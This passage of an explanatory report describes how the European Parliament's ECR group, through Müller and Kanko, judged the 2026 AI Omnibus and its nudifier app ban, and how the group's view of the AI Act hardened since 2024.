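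Müller had given the reason in the debate the day before. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, he thought the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. He added in the ECR Group's *Nudifier ban adopted, but AI Omnibus falls short on simplification* that the Commission was taking more powers from the member states. Assita Kanko, the group's negotiator in the Civil Liberties Committee, was more positive and considered the longer deadlines better than nothing, especially together with the ban on nudifier apps. Kanko belongs to the New Flemish Alliance, whose members had all abstained on the AI Act.

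What the group wanted for business had changed little since 2023. It still wanted more room for research and less compliance work for small firms, but its assessment of the law had become harsher. In 2024 Złotowski told Parliament that the Act reflected these priorities, whereas in 2026 Müller spoke of a system that "prioritises control over creativity". None of the group's three statements on the Omnibus called for the Act's repeal, though. The group objected that the Omnibus loosened the rules too little.

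The group had also changed. After the European elections of June 2024 it had new members and negotiators, and by the Omnibus vote it had grown from 68 members to 81. The abstention in 2026 shows that this larger group wanted lighter rules than the Omnibus offered, but not that the members who voted for the AI Act in 2024 had come to regret it.
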